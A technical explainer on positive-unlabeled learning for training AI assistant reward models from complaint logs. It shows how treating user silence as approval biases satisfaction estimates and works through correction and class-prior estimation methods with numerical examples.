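# Positive-unlabeled learning when user silence is treated as approval

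## Complaints, silence and the positive-unlabeled setting

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning means training a two-class classifier when only some members of one class are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. Developers of AI assistants meet this problem when they learn from users' complaints. They mark as bad every past conversation in which the user objected, corrected the assistant or pressed thumbs-down, mark all the others as good, and train a model on the result. Users who got a wrong answer and closed the window look the same in the log as users who got what they came for, so both kinds of conversation are marked good.

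The team's model is usually a reward model, which scores responses. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the reward model to approximate what users prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, a second model that produces the responses, so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model's errors about users therefore become part of what the policy learns to aim for.

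*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme of this kind. The scheme sorts users' prompts after a response into two classes. A "refinement" is an attempt to repair a failure in the response, and it counts against the response. A "follow-up" counts as a sign that the user has reached the goal. A language model applies these labels to conversation logs, and reinforcement learning on the labeled data makes responses that lead to refinements less likely. The scheme has no third class, so if a user gives up on one question and moves to another, the response would presumably count as a success. The document is a technical disclosure, which puts a technique on public record, and is not evidence that any deployed product works this way.

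Intercom, a software company, counts a customer's silence as a resolution when it bills for Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of other businesses. It charges $0.99 per resolution, including "assumed resolutions", in which the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Intercom's help page, this applies even to customers who leave frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. It is less clear whether assumed resolutions also serve as training labels. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained its own model with reinforcement learning grounded in "real resolution outcomes", and the company's page on training custom models for Fin describes learning from "every successful resolution". Neither account separates assumed resolutions from those that a customer confirmed.

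Other teams don't treat silence as approval. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' prompts to a coding assistant, labels an unrelated next question "Cannot Judge" instead of "Satisfied". Counting silence as approval is thus a labeling decision, and PU learning offers a way to work out how much error it introduces.

### Notation

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field by Bekker and Davis (2020), uses medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that a doctor has diagnosed in a patient, but not the diseases that the patient lacks. A missing diagnosis may mean that the patient does not have the disease or that the patient never went to the doctor. An unlabeled case may therefore be a negative or a positive that nobody labeled.

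For an assistant, the condition to diagnose is dissatisfaction. A dissatisfied conversation is one in which the user was not satisfied, whether or not they said so. A complaint is any recorded sign of dissatisfaction, such as a correction, an objection or a thumbs-down. Silence is the absence of a recorded complaint, so users who keep talking, change the subject or leave without complaining all count as silent. The letter x stands for the features of a conversation and its user that might matter, such as the topic, the response, or how long the person has used the product.

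| Symbol | Meaning | Usual name in PU papers |
|---|---|---|
| d(x) | Probability that a conversation with features x is dissatisfied | Probability of the positive class |
| s | 1 for a complaint, 0 for silence | Labeled or unlabeled |
| π | Base rate: share of all conversations that are dissatisfied | Class prior |
| c | Label frequency: share of dissatisfied conversations in which the user complains | Label frequency |
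| e(x) | Complaint propensity: probability that a dissatisfied user complains, given x | Propensity score |
| g(x) | Probability of a complaint, given x | Output of a "non-traditional" classifier |

The right-hand column is easy to misread. PU papers call the labeled class "positive" in the way a medical test is positive, meaning that the thing being tested for is present. Here that thing is dissatisfaction, so a "positive example" is an unhappy user and a "negative example" is a happy one. In the literature on AI assistants, "positive feedback" means praise, so a reader who confuses the two uses will get every result backwards. The term "labeled class" avoids this confusion, and for complaint data it always means the dissatisfied conversations. Notation also varies, with Bekker and Davis writing the class prior as α and many other papers using π.

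### What the naive classifier estimates

A classifier that learns from silence counted as satisfaction is a naive classifier. It learns to predict the label that it sees, which is s. The probability of a complaint splits into two parts, according to whether the user is dissatisfied:

g(x) = P(s = 1 | dissatisfied, x) · d(x) + P(s = 1 | satisfied, x) · (1 − d(x))

The first probability on the right is e(x), by definition. The second is zero if satisfied users never complain, which PU learning takes for granted. What remains is

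g(x) = e(x) d(x).

Wang, Yang and colleagues model recorded feedback as a similar product: the user's preference multiplied by a variable for whether the user acts on it. Their method also assumes that preference and action are independent given the features. The identity above holds without this assumption because e(x) refers only to dissatisfied users.

Averaging over all conversations gives the overall complaint rate. A share π of conversations is dissatisfied, and in a share c of those the user complains, so

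complaint rate = cπ.

The label frequency c is the average of e(x) over dissatisfied conversations only, so the number of satisfied conversations does not affect it.

More data will make the estimate of g(x) more precise, but will not bring it any closer to d(x). Suppose the classifier gives a certain kind of conversation a 5% chance of a complaint. Its output would be the same whether 5% of these users are dissatisfied and all of them complain, or half are dissatisfied and one in ten of those complains. If e(x) equals c everywhere, which is the selected completely at random (SCAR) assumption, g(x) is d(x) scaled down by a constant. If e(x) varies with features that the learner can observe, which is the selected at random (SAR) assumption, the scaling differs from one conversation to another.

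A team that wants a reward will typically take the probability of no complaint, 1 − g(x). Written out, this is

1 − g(x) = (1 − d(x)) + d(x)(1 − e(x)).

The reward gives equal weight to the first term, the probability that the user is satisfied, and the second, the probability that the user is dissatisfied and silent.

### An example with 10,000 conversations

A log might contain 10,000 conversations in which 20% of users are dissatisfied (π = 20%) and a quarter of the dissatisfied users complain (c = 25%).

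| | Complaint | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The team can see only the bottom row. It counts 500 complaints in 10,000 conversations and concludes that 95% of its users are satisfied, when the true figure is 80%. Among the 9,500 silent conversations, 1,500 are dissatisfied, or 15.8%. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, give the general formula for this hidden share:

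π(1 − c) / (1 − πc) = 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8%.

Silence is weak evidence of satisfaction, but the team treats it as certain. Users are satisfied in 80% of all conversations and in 84.2% of silent ones. Every conversation marked bad really does have a dissatisfied user, so all the errors are among those marked good, where nearly one in six users is dissatisfied. As a result, three quarters of all conversations with dissatisfied users enter training as good examples.

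The bottom row does not determine the values in the rows above it. The same 500 complaints would appear if only 5% of users were dissatisfied and all of them complained, in which case silence would mean approval, as the team assumes. They would also appear if half of all users were dissatisfied and one in ten of those complained, but then 4,500 of the 9,500 silent conversations, or 47%, would be failures. Bekker and Davis note that knowing either c or π is enough to calculate the other from the share of labeled examples. Without either, the team cannot tell from a 5% complaint rate whether the assistant is very good or poor.

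### The mirror case, where only approval leaves a trace

Some systems record approval but have no reliable record of disapproval. Satisfaction is then the labeled class, and a naive reading treats silence as displeasure. Wang, Yang and colleagues use copying as their main example. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but a user may also find an answer useful and not copy it. The propensity to copy also varies with the kind of conversation. In their illustration, people who ask factual questions often copy a satisfactory answer, whereas people in open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, whatever they think of it.

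*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the heart reactions users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. Meta labeled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 otherwise, although only about 0.1% of messages receive one. To give the model enough positive examples, Meta raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples.

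The algebra is the same as before with the classes exchanged, but counting silence as disapproval understates satisfaction, whereas counting it as approval overstates it. Understatement is probably easier to notice. Nobody at Meta would believe that 99.9% of responses had failed, and Han and colleagues say their model predicts the probability of a heart, which they call a proxy and do not equate with satisfaction. A dashboard showing 95% satisfaction is less obviously wrong.

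### One log or two samples

PU data can arise in two ways, and the difference affects which methods a team may use. In the example above, complaints and silent conversations come from one log, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario. In what they call the case-control scenario, someone draws two datasets separately, one from the labeled class only and the other from the whole population. An assistant's developers would be in this position if they collected complaints from a support desk and independently drew a random sample of all conversations, with the complaint marks removed. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the newer names "one-sample" and "two-sample" for these scenarios, respectively.

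If the unlabeled data are a random sample of all conversations, they contain dissatisfied ones at the base rate, 20% in the example. The silent part of a single log contains 15.8%, because some dissatisfied conversations drew complaints and so are not in it. The identity "complaint rate = cπ" also holds only for the single log. With two samples, the ratio of complaints to other conversations depends on how many of each the team chose to collect, not on how often users complain.

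Many PU methods assume two samples. A common type calculates the classifier's average loss on the unlabeled data as if every user there were satisfied, then subtracts the part that comes from dissatisfied users, which it estimates from the complaints and weights by π. On a single log, this subtracts for 20% dissatisfied users when the unlabeled data contains only 15.8%, so the estimated loss is too low. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk show that taking the average over all conversations in the log, including complaints, corrects this.

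How much this matters depends on c. In an illustration with a base rate of one half, Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk find the two kinds of unlabeled data almost indistinguishable when c is 10% and very different when c is 90%. In their experiments, the choice of method mattered most when at least half of the labeled class carried labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that two-sample methods lose much of their accuracy on one-sample data unless adapted. A chat log is one-sample data. If few dissatisfied users complain, picking the wrong variant will do limited damage, but the correction takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to omit it.

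### When a complaint is not a sign of a bad response

The derivation of g(x) = e(x)d(x) dropped one term by assuming that satisfied users never complain. PU papers build this assumption into the definition of the problem, where every labeled example truly belongs to the labeled class, but it is only an approximation for conversation logs. If satisfied users produce a recorded complaint with probability f, the complaint rate becomes cπ + f(1 − π). Satisfied users are usually the large majority, so even a small f can add many false complaints. In the example, f = 1% adds 80 false complaints to the 500 true ones, so almost 14% of the conversations marked bad come from satisfied users.

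Most complaints in a chat log are ordinary sentences that a classifier has to recognize, and its misreadings are one source of false complaints. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) reports tests of a small model that sorts customers' replies into positive, negative and no feedback. Of the replies it marked as negative, 93% were also negative according to the larger language model that Intercom used as its reference. The remaining 7% would enter a log as false complaints. The small model also missed about 9% of the negative replies, and a missed complaint lowers the label frequency exactly as if the user had kept quiet. Intercom notes that the reference model also makes mistakes, so the true error rates are uncertain.

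Refusals raise a harder problem. A user who objects to a correct refusal of a dangerous request is genuinely dissatisfied, but the complaint is wrong as a judgment of the response. The assumption therefore holds for a team that wants to predict satisfaction but fails for one that wants to predict quality, which is normally the goal when training a reward model. Some labeling rules make this problem worse. A prompt in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instructs a language model to count a change of approach after a refusal as implicit criticism, for instance when the user asks how to change an IP address. If the refusal was correct, this rule marks a good response as bad.

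In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how complaints about justified refusals affect a reward model. They trained it on users' reactions in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and left out reactions that remained neutral, so silence did not count as approval. A separate check for complaints about justified refusals corrected about 572 examples in a dataset of roughly 186,000. When they trained the smaller of their two models without this check, its accuracy on test items where refusing was the better response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on items where a helpful answer was better rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had learned to prefer answering almost regardless of the request. The refusal score is sensitive, and removing an unrelated step of the pipeline also lowered it by 22 points, but the fall is still large for a correction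 that changed about 0.3% of the data.

Treating silence as disapproval has the same weakness. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes penalized valid refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that refuses their request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly. They left the bias in place and used a separate safety reward to counteract it.

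## Theory when every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain

Selected completely at random (SCAR) is the assumption that all dissatisfied users are equally likely to complain, whoever they are and whatever they asked. For example, a newcomer who gets a dull poem is as likely to complain as a daily user who gets a broken spreadsheet formula. In symbols, e(x) = c for every x. The conversations that drew complaints are then a random sample of all the dissatisfied conversations in the log, so a developer can learn from them what dissatisfaction looks like in general.

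Real dissatisfied users are unlikely to all be equally likely to complain. Bekker and Davis nevertheless find that most PU methods assume the labeled examples are selected completely at random from the positives (SCAR), because this reduces the problem to ordinary classification with minor changes. They consider the assumption often reasonable when someone collects the labeled examples as a separate sample. It is harder to defend for a chat log, where users decide whether to complain.

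Putting c in place of e(x) in the identity g(x) = e(x)d(x) gives

g(x) = c · d(x).

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved this result.

### What survives and what breaks

If a quarter of dissatisfied users complain (c = 25%), the naive classifier's outputs compare with the truth as follows.

| Probability of dissatisfaction, d(x) | Naive output, g(x) | Naive satisfaction score, 1 − g(x) |
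|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 25% | 75% |

g(x) ranks conversations in the same order as d(x), so a developer who wants to review the worst 2% of conversations, or pick the best of several candidate responses, would make the same choices with either. A threshold that catches 70% of complaints also catches 70% of all dissatisfied conversations, because the complaints are a random sample of them. These results hold for the exact g(x), but a classifier trained on few complaints gives a noisy estimate. Because c shrinks the gaps between conversations' scores, noise can more easily reverse the order of conversations with similar scores.

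The satisfaction score is on the wrong scale. In the last row, it is 75% even though every user is dissatisfied. Elkan and Noto point out that g(x) cannot exceed c, so if c is below 50%, a rule that flags conversations with g(x) above 50% would flag none of them. The correct threshold for g(x) is c/2, which is 12.5% here.

Reported satisfaction rates have the same fault. In the example of 10,000 conversations, the naive rate is 95% and the true rate is 80%. If a new version of the assistant cuts complaints from 5% to 4%, dissatisfaction falls from 20% to 16%, provided c stays the same. The dashboard correctly shows dissatisfaction falling by one fifth, but it shows satisfaction rising by one percentage point instead of four. A developer who weighs that gain against a higher running cost might wrongly reject the new version.

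Counting silence as satisfaction in the test data also lowers test scores. Even if a classifier flags only dissatisfied conversations, its measured precision will be 25%, because only a quarter of those conversations contain complaints. The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a random dissatisfied conversation scores higher than a random satisfied one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100%, but it would get only 92.1% when measured on complaints against silent conversations, because 15.8% of the silent conversations are dissatisfied too and a complaint outscores those only half the time. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that developers can correct such measures if they know what share of the unlabeled data belongs to each class.

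### Dividing by the label frequency

The simplest correction is to divide the classifier's output by c. If the classifier gives a certain kind of conversation a 10% chance of a complaint, and c is 25%, then

d(x) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40.

Elkan and Noto tested this method on artificial data with 500 positive points, a fifth of them labeled, and 1,000 negative points. They estimated c as 0.1928, close to the true 0.2. After dividing by this estimate, their classifier drew nearly the same boundary as one trained on all the true labels, at least in the region where both classes had many points.

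The division requires a value for c, which a developer cannot read directly from the log, and any error in c causes an error in the result. With c = 0.20 instead of 0.25, the answer above would be 0.50.

It also needs g(x) to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 10% of the conversations with an output of 10% contain complaints. Elkan and Noto note that logistic regression is usually calibrated, while support vector machines and decision trees need a further step to rescale their outputs. Changing the mix of training examples, as Meta did with its heart reactions, breaks calibration. A model trained on such a mix can still rank conversations correctly, but the developer must adjust its outputs to match the original mix before dividing.

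An output above c is a warning sign, because dividing it by c gives a probability above 1. With c = 0.25, for example, an output of 0.30 gives 1.2. Noise can cause this in a few conversations, but if it happens reliably, either the value of c is too low or SCAR is false.

### Weighting the silent conversations

A second correction changes the training data. It needs the probability that a user is dissatisfied given that the user stayed silent, which is lower than d(x) because some of the dissatisfied users have already complained. Among conversations with features x, a share (1 − c)d(x) is both dissatisfied and silent, and a share 1 − g(x) is silent. Dividing the first by the second, and replacing d(x) with g(x)/c, gives

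w(x) = ((1 − c) / c) · g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

With c = 0.25 and g(x) = 0.10, this is 3 × 0.10/0.90, or one in three. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such conversations, 400 have dissatisfied users, of whom 100 complain and 300 stay silent. The 600 satisfied users are also silent, so 300 of the 900 silent users, or one third, are dissatisfied.

Elkan and Noto use these weights to train a second classifier:

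1. Train the naive classifier and calculate w(x) for every silent conversation.
2. Make two copies of each silent conversation. Mark one as dissatisfied, with weight w(x), and the other as satisfied, with weight 1 − w(x).
3. Keep every complaint as a dissatisfied example with full weight.
4. Train again on the weighted data.

A silent conversation like the one above therefore counts in training as one third of a bad example and two thirds of a good one. Treating silence as approval would count it as entirely good. Some earlier methods also gave unlabeled examples less weight, but they used the same weight for all of them and chose it by trial and error.

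Elkan and Noto tested both corrections, weighting and division, on database records of proteins. They had 2,453 labeled records and 4,906 unlabeled ones, and earlier manual checks had shown that 348 of the unlabeled records belonged to the labeled class. A classifier trained on all the true labels reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for weighting and 95.0% for division. The best earlier method reached 94.7% and took 621 training runs, while weighting took two.

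These gaps are small partly because there was little to correct. About 88% of the records in the labeled class had labels, so only 7% of the unlabeled records belonged to that class. The correction matters far more if only a quarter of dissatisfied users complain.

### Estimating the loss without satisfied examples

Both corrections start from a naive classifier and inherit its errors. Another approach changes what the training minimizes. A classifier normally learns by minimizing its risk, which is its average loss, and the loss measures how far each output is from the true answer. The risk has two parts:

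risk = π × (average loss on dissatisfied conversations) + (1 − π) × (average loss on satisfied conversations).

Under SCAR, complaints are enough to estimate the first average. The second is taken over conversations with satisfied users, which the log doesn't identify. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to estimate the second average without knowing which users were satisfied.

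The first step is to calculate the loss on every conversation in the log as if all users were satisfied. This total includes the dissatisfied conversations, measured against the wrong answer. They make up a share π of the log, and the complaints show how large their loss is on average. Subtracting their part leaves the part that comes from satisfied conversations:

risk = πA + (U − πB).

- A is the average loss on complaints when the right answer is "dissatisfied".
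- B is the average loss on the same complaints if the answer were "satisfied".
- U is the average loss on all conversations if the answer were "satisfied".

For any fixed classifier this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, provided that SCAR holds and π is right.

The formula is easiest to check with a loss that simply counts mistakes. It then becomes

error rate = 2π × (share of complaints missed) + (share of all conversations flagged) − π.

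Suppose a classifier misses 30% of complaints and flags 24% of the log. With π = 20%, the error rate is 0.12 + 0.24 − 0.20 = 16%. In the log of 10,000, this classifier misses 600 of the 2,000 dissatisfied conversations and wrongly flags 1,000 satisfied ones, which makes 1,600 mistakes. The developer can calculate this total without knowing which conversations were misclassified.

Training requires a smoother loss than a count of mistakes, and the shorter formula remains valid only if that loss is symmetric. A loss is symmetric if an output's loss against "dissatisfied" and its loss against "satisfied" always add up to the same number. Du Plessis and colleagues found that the hinge loss, a common choice that is not symmetric, can move the boundary to the wrong place. In one test with handwritten digits, where 90% of the data belonged to the labeled class, the classifier trained with hinge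 loss put every digit in that class. The widely used logistic loss is not symmetric either, so a developer who uses it needs the version with A, B and U.

A wrong base rate causes the two kinds of mistake to be weighted incorrectly. Du Plessis and colleagues show that if the developer uses an estimate π̂ in place of the true base rate π, missed dissatisfaction gets a weight of 2π̂ − π instead of π. If π̂ is half the true value or less, this weight is zero or negative, and the classifier minimizes the weighted error by flagging nothing. Treating silence as satisfaction has the same effect in the example, because it uses the 5% complaint rate as the base rate when the true value is 20%. Du Plessis and colleagues also find that the accuracy of π̂ matters most when the true base rate is small, which is likely for an assistant that satisfies most of its users.

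### Why flexible networks push the risk below zero

In the example log, each complaint stands for four dissatisfied conversations: itself and three silent ones. The formula therefore counts each complaint's loss against "dissatisfied" four times and subtracts its loss against "satisfied" three times. The subtraction is meant to cancel the loss from the three silent conversations, which are wrongly scored as "satisfied" in U.

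This works if the classifier scores complaints the same way as the silent conversations they stand for. A large neural network can instead memorize the 500 complaints. If it gives them extreme scores for dissatisfaction, their loss against "satisfied" becomes very large, and the formula subtracts three times that loss for each complaint. Meanwhile, the network can score every silent conversation as satisfied. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the estimated risk can then fall below zero without limit, although the true risk is never negative. The network is then separating complaints from silence, as the naive classifier does.

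*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a network trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The training set had 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero, while the risk on new digits stopped improving and ended up higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

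Their remedy uses the fact that U − πB estimates the loss from satisfied conversations, which cannot be negative. They replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

risk = πA + max(0, U − πB).

During training, Kiryo and colleagues check this term on each small batch of data. If it is negative, they adjust the network to raise it, which counteracts the memorization. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but they prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

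In tests of the two versions on four datasets, with 1,000 labeled examples in each, only the original version overfitted. On three of the datasets, the non-negative version also beat ordinary training on a limited number of true labels from both classes. The base rates in these tests were between 40% and 50%, so the method's performance is less certain when dissatisfaction is much rarer.

Kiryo and colleagues also tried base rates that were up to 20% too low or too high. Low values did more harm than high ones, and on three of the four datasets a slightly high value worked at least as well as the true one. A developer who is unsure of π should probably choose a slightly high estimate when using this method.

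### Adding the complaints back

PU papers define U as the loss on "unlabeled" data, but when the data comes from a single log, U must also include the loss on the complaints. A developer therefore has to use the complaints twice, once for A and B and again for U.

If the complaints are left out, the classifier with the 16% error rate gets an estimate of 13.6%. It flags 2,400 conversations, including 350 complaints, so it flags 2,050 of the 9,500 silent ones, or 21.6%, and the estimate uses this figure instead of 24%. The gap is larger for better classifiers. A perfect one would flag 15.8% of the silent conversations, and its estimated error rate would be −4.2%. The non-negative version doesn't prevent this, because it would treat the perfect classifier as overfitted and push it away from the right answer.

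In their 2025 comparison of PU methods, Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how much this mistake lowers accuracy. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and divided each into two classes in two different ways. The table gives the accuracy of the unbiased and non-negative methods on data that simulate a single log.

| Task | Unbiased, labeled examples left out of U | Unbiased, added back | Non-negative, left out | Non-negative, added back |
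|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first division | 80.2% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second division | 66.2% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNette, first division | 71.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| ImageNette, second division | 60.4% | 72.6% | 69.8% | 74.4% |

Without the correction, the tested methods became less accurate as the number of labeled examples rose, even though more labels provide more information. This probably happened because the mismatch grows with the label frequency. The correction lowered the accuracy of one more complex method, Dist-PU, on two of the four tasks, although Dist-PU's results also varied a lot between runs.

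### Choosing a model without known satisfied users

A developer usually trains several models with different settings and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that many PU methods rely on validation data with true labels for both classes. For an assistant, such data would have to include conversations whose users are known to be satisfied. A developer with enough of these conversations could use ordinary supervised learning instead.

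They examined two substitutes that need only labeled and unlabeled examples. The first, proxy accuracy, rearranges the error formula:

proxy accuracy = 2π × (share of complaints flagged) + (share of all conversations not flagged).

Its expected value is the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks models correctly if the developer knows π. The second, proxy AUC, is the probability that a random complaint scores higher than a random silent conversation. Its values are too low, as in the 92.1% example, but under SCAR they also rank models correctly on average, and computing them requires neither π nor c.

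However, proxy AUC is a poor guide to accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 task, using it to choose settings for the P3MIX-E method gave models with a true AUC of 92.6% but an accuracy of 50%, because they ranked the images well but put every image in the labeled class. Using proxy accuracy instead raised accuracy to 72.7% and lowered AUC to 88.8%. Proxy AUC is therefore suitable if the developer only wants to compare responses. For flagging conversations, proxy accuracy is the better guide, but it requires knowing π.

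Wang, Wu and colleagues compared 17 methods and found that none was best on every dataset and measure, and that some of the early, simple ones did well. *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on eight datasets and found trade-offs between performance and efficiency. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, *PU-Bench* assumed that validation data with true labels were available, so its results may be better than a developer with only a complaint log could achieve.

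Wang, Wu and colleagues used fairly small sets of images, digits and letters, and removed labels at random, so SCAR held by design. Their results show that the corrections work when SCAR holds, but not how well they work on conversations where users choose whether to complain.

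## Theory of the label frequency: how many dissatisfied users complain

The corrections in the previous section need either the label frequency c or the base rate π. A team that counts silence as approval has assumed, usually without noticing, that c = 1, meaning that every dissatisfied user complains. Under SCAR, g(x) = c · d(x), so the naive classifier is right about dissatisfaction only if that assumption holds. Bekker and Davis call it "negativity". They say it obviously does not hold, but people often make it anyway because it lets them use standard classification methods.

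### Why the complaint rate cannot reveal c

The complaint rate fixes only the product cπ. Each row of this table gives the 5% rate of the example log.

| Dissatisfied users who complain, c | Users who are dissatisfied, π | Silent users who are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is the team's assumption. In the bottom row the assistant fails everyone, and one user in twenty says so.

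Reading the conversations does not determine c either, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows with a general argument. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,500 silent dissatisfied users in the example log, picked at random, were actually satisfied. Then π is 10% instead of 20%, and c is 50% instead of 25%. The complaints are still a random sample of the dissatisfied conversations, so SCAR still holds, and the log is unchanged. The satisfied class now contains many conversations that look like failures, but the team has no labeled satisfied conversations with which to rule this out.

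### What the log can rule out

Complaint rates in different groups do set limits. Under SCAR, a group's complaint rate is c times the share of its users who are dissatisfied. That share is at most 100%, so c is at least as high as the complaint rate in any group. If users complain in 20% of conversations about tax, for example, then c is at least 20%. With an overall complaint rate of 5%, π is at most 0.05/0.20 = 25%. Since c is at most 100%, π is also at least 5%. In general,

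highest group rate ≤ c ≤ 1,

overall rate ≤ π ≤ overall rate / highest group rate.

SCAR alone cannot narrow this range. For any c between 20% and 100%, dividing every g(x) by c gives probabilities no higher than 1, and these reproduce the log exactly. Counting silence as approval means assuming c is 100%, which gives the fewest dissatisfied users.

The groups must depend only on what the team knew before the user reacted. If the features include the user's next message, a classifier can pick out the users who wrote "that's wrong". All of them complained, so the bound would give c = 1. That value would be meaningless, because SCAR cannot hold when the features contain the complaint.

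Small groups can also mislead. Among thousands of groups of ten conversations, a few will contain four complaints by luck, so finding one does not prove that c is at least 40%. A team can avoid this error by using one part of the log to choose the group and another to measure its complaint rate.

### Anchors and irreducibility

The bound becomes an estimate if the team assumes that some recognizable kind of conversation dissatisfies every user. The complaint rate for that kind, which PU papers call an anchor set, then equals c. If conversations about tax were an anchor set in the example above, c would be exactly 20% and π exactly 25%. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) defines an anchor set as a set of cases that occur only in the labeled class. It also requires the set to make up at least a fixed share of that class,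 since a very rare anchor set would supply too few complaints to measure.

Irreducibility is the weaker assumption that the distribution of satisfied conversations is not a mixture containing the distribution of dissatisfied ones. This excludes the alternative above, in which 1,000 satisfied conversations had the same distribution as the failures. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show that under this assumption d(x) must reach 1 or come arbitrarily close to it.

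*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives a case with irreducibility but no anchor. Suppose a measure of response delay follows a bell curve in each class, with the same spread but a higher average among dissatisfied conversations. As the delay grows, dissatisfaction becomes more and more certain, but no delay rules out a satisfied user. Irreducibility is the weaker assumption, and an estimator that relies on it alone may approach the true value arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021).

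Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that all these assumptions attribute missing labels as far as possible to a low label frequency, c. The usual estimators therefore estimate π, the share of dissatisfied users, as the highest value consistent with the log, whereas counting silence as approval gives the lowest.

### How the main estimators work

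The methods are easiest to compare on one log, so the table divides the example log into three kinds of conversation, with "broken" conversations as the anchor. The team cannot see the column of dissatisfied users.

| Kind | Conversations | Dissatisfied | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 15% |
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 400 | 100 | 1.25% |
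| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 5% |

**The held-out average.** Elkan and Noto train the naive classifier on part of the log and average its outputs over complaints kept out of training. If no satisfied conversation resembles a dissatisfied one, every complaint gets an output of c, so the average equals c. In the table, half of the complaints get 25%, three in ten get 15% and the rest get 1.25%. The average is 17.25%, below the true c of 25%, so the method estimates π at 29% when the true value is 20%. *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) traces this error to the overlap between the classes. The classifier estimates the probability of a complaint among similar conversations, and its output falls below c when some of those conversations have satisfied users.

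**Tree induction.** Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, search directly for the highest group rate. Their method, TIcE, splits the log by one feature after another, as a decision tree does, and follows the branches where labeled examples are most concentrated. In the table, it would find the broken conversations and return 25%. It searches on one part of the data, measures on the rest, and subtracts a margin for chance. dos Reis and colleagues note that this margin can make the estimate of c too low. They also found that choosing the splits at random worked about as well.

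**Kernel mean embedding.** Ramaswamy and colleagues guess a value for π, the share of dissatisfied conversations. They subtract that share from the whole log, in the same proportions as the complaints, and check whether what remains could be a real distribution. The three kinds of conversation make up 10%, 10% and 80% of the log, and 50%, 30% and 20% of the complaints. Subtracting 20% removes 10, 6 and 4 points, which leaves 0, 4 and 76. Subtracting 25% would remove 12.5 points from the broken conversations, which have only 10. Since a share cannot be negative, 25% is too high, and the largest guess that works is 20%.

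Real conversations do not come sorted into three kinds, but the same subtraction is possible with a kernel mean embedding, which represents each distribution by its average in a space with very many dimensions. The method measures how far the remainder is from the nearest valid distribution. This distance stays near zero until the guess for π passes the true value, then rises. The estimate is the point where the rise begins. Under a condition similar to having an anchor, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the size of the smaller sample.

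**Best bin estimation.** Garg and colleagues train a classifier to tell labeled from unlabeled examples, then rank held-out examples by its score. For each threshold they calculate

share of all conversations above it / share of complaints above it.

If only the broken conversations are above the threshold, this is 10%/50% = 20%. Adding the mixed ones gives 20%/80% = 25%, and including everything gives 100%. The smallest ratio is the estimate of π. The reason is that the ratio equals

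π + (1 − π) × (share of satisfied conversations above it / share of dissatisfied conversations above it),

and the second term disappears when no satisfied conversation scores above the threshold. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as its highest scores go almost entirely to dissatisfied conversations. To avoid relying on a handful of complaints, the method chooses the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit, not simply the lowest ratio.

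"All conversations" has to include the complaints here too, or the smallest ratio would be 15.8% instead of 20%.

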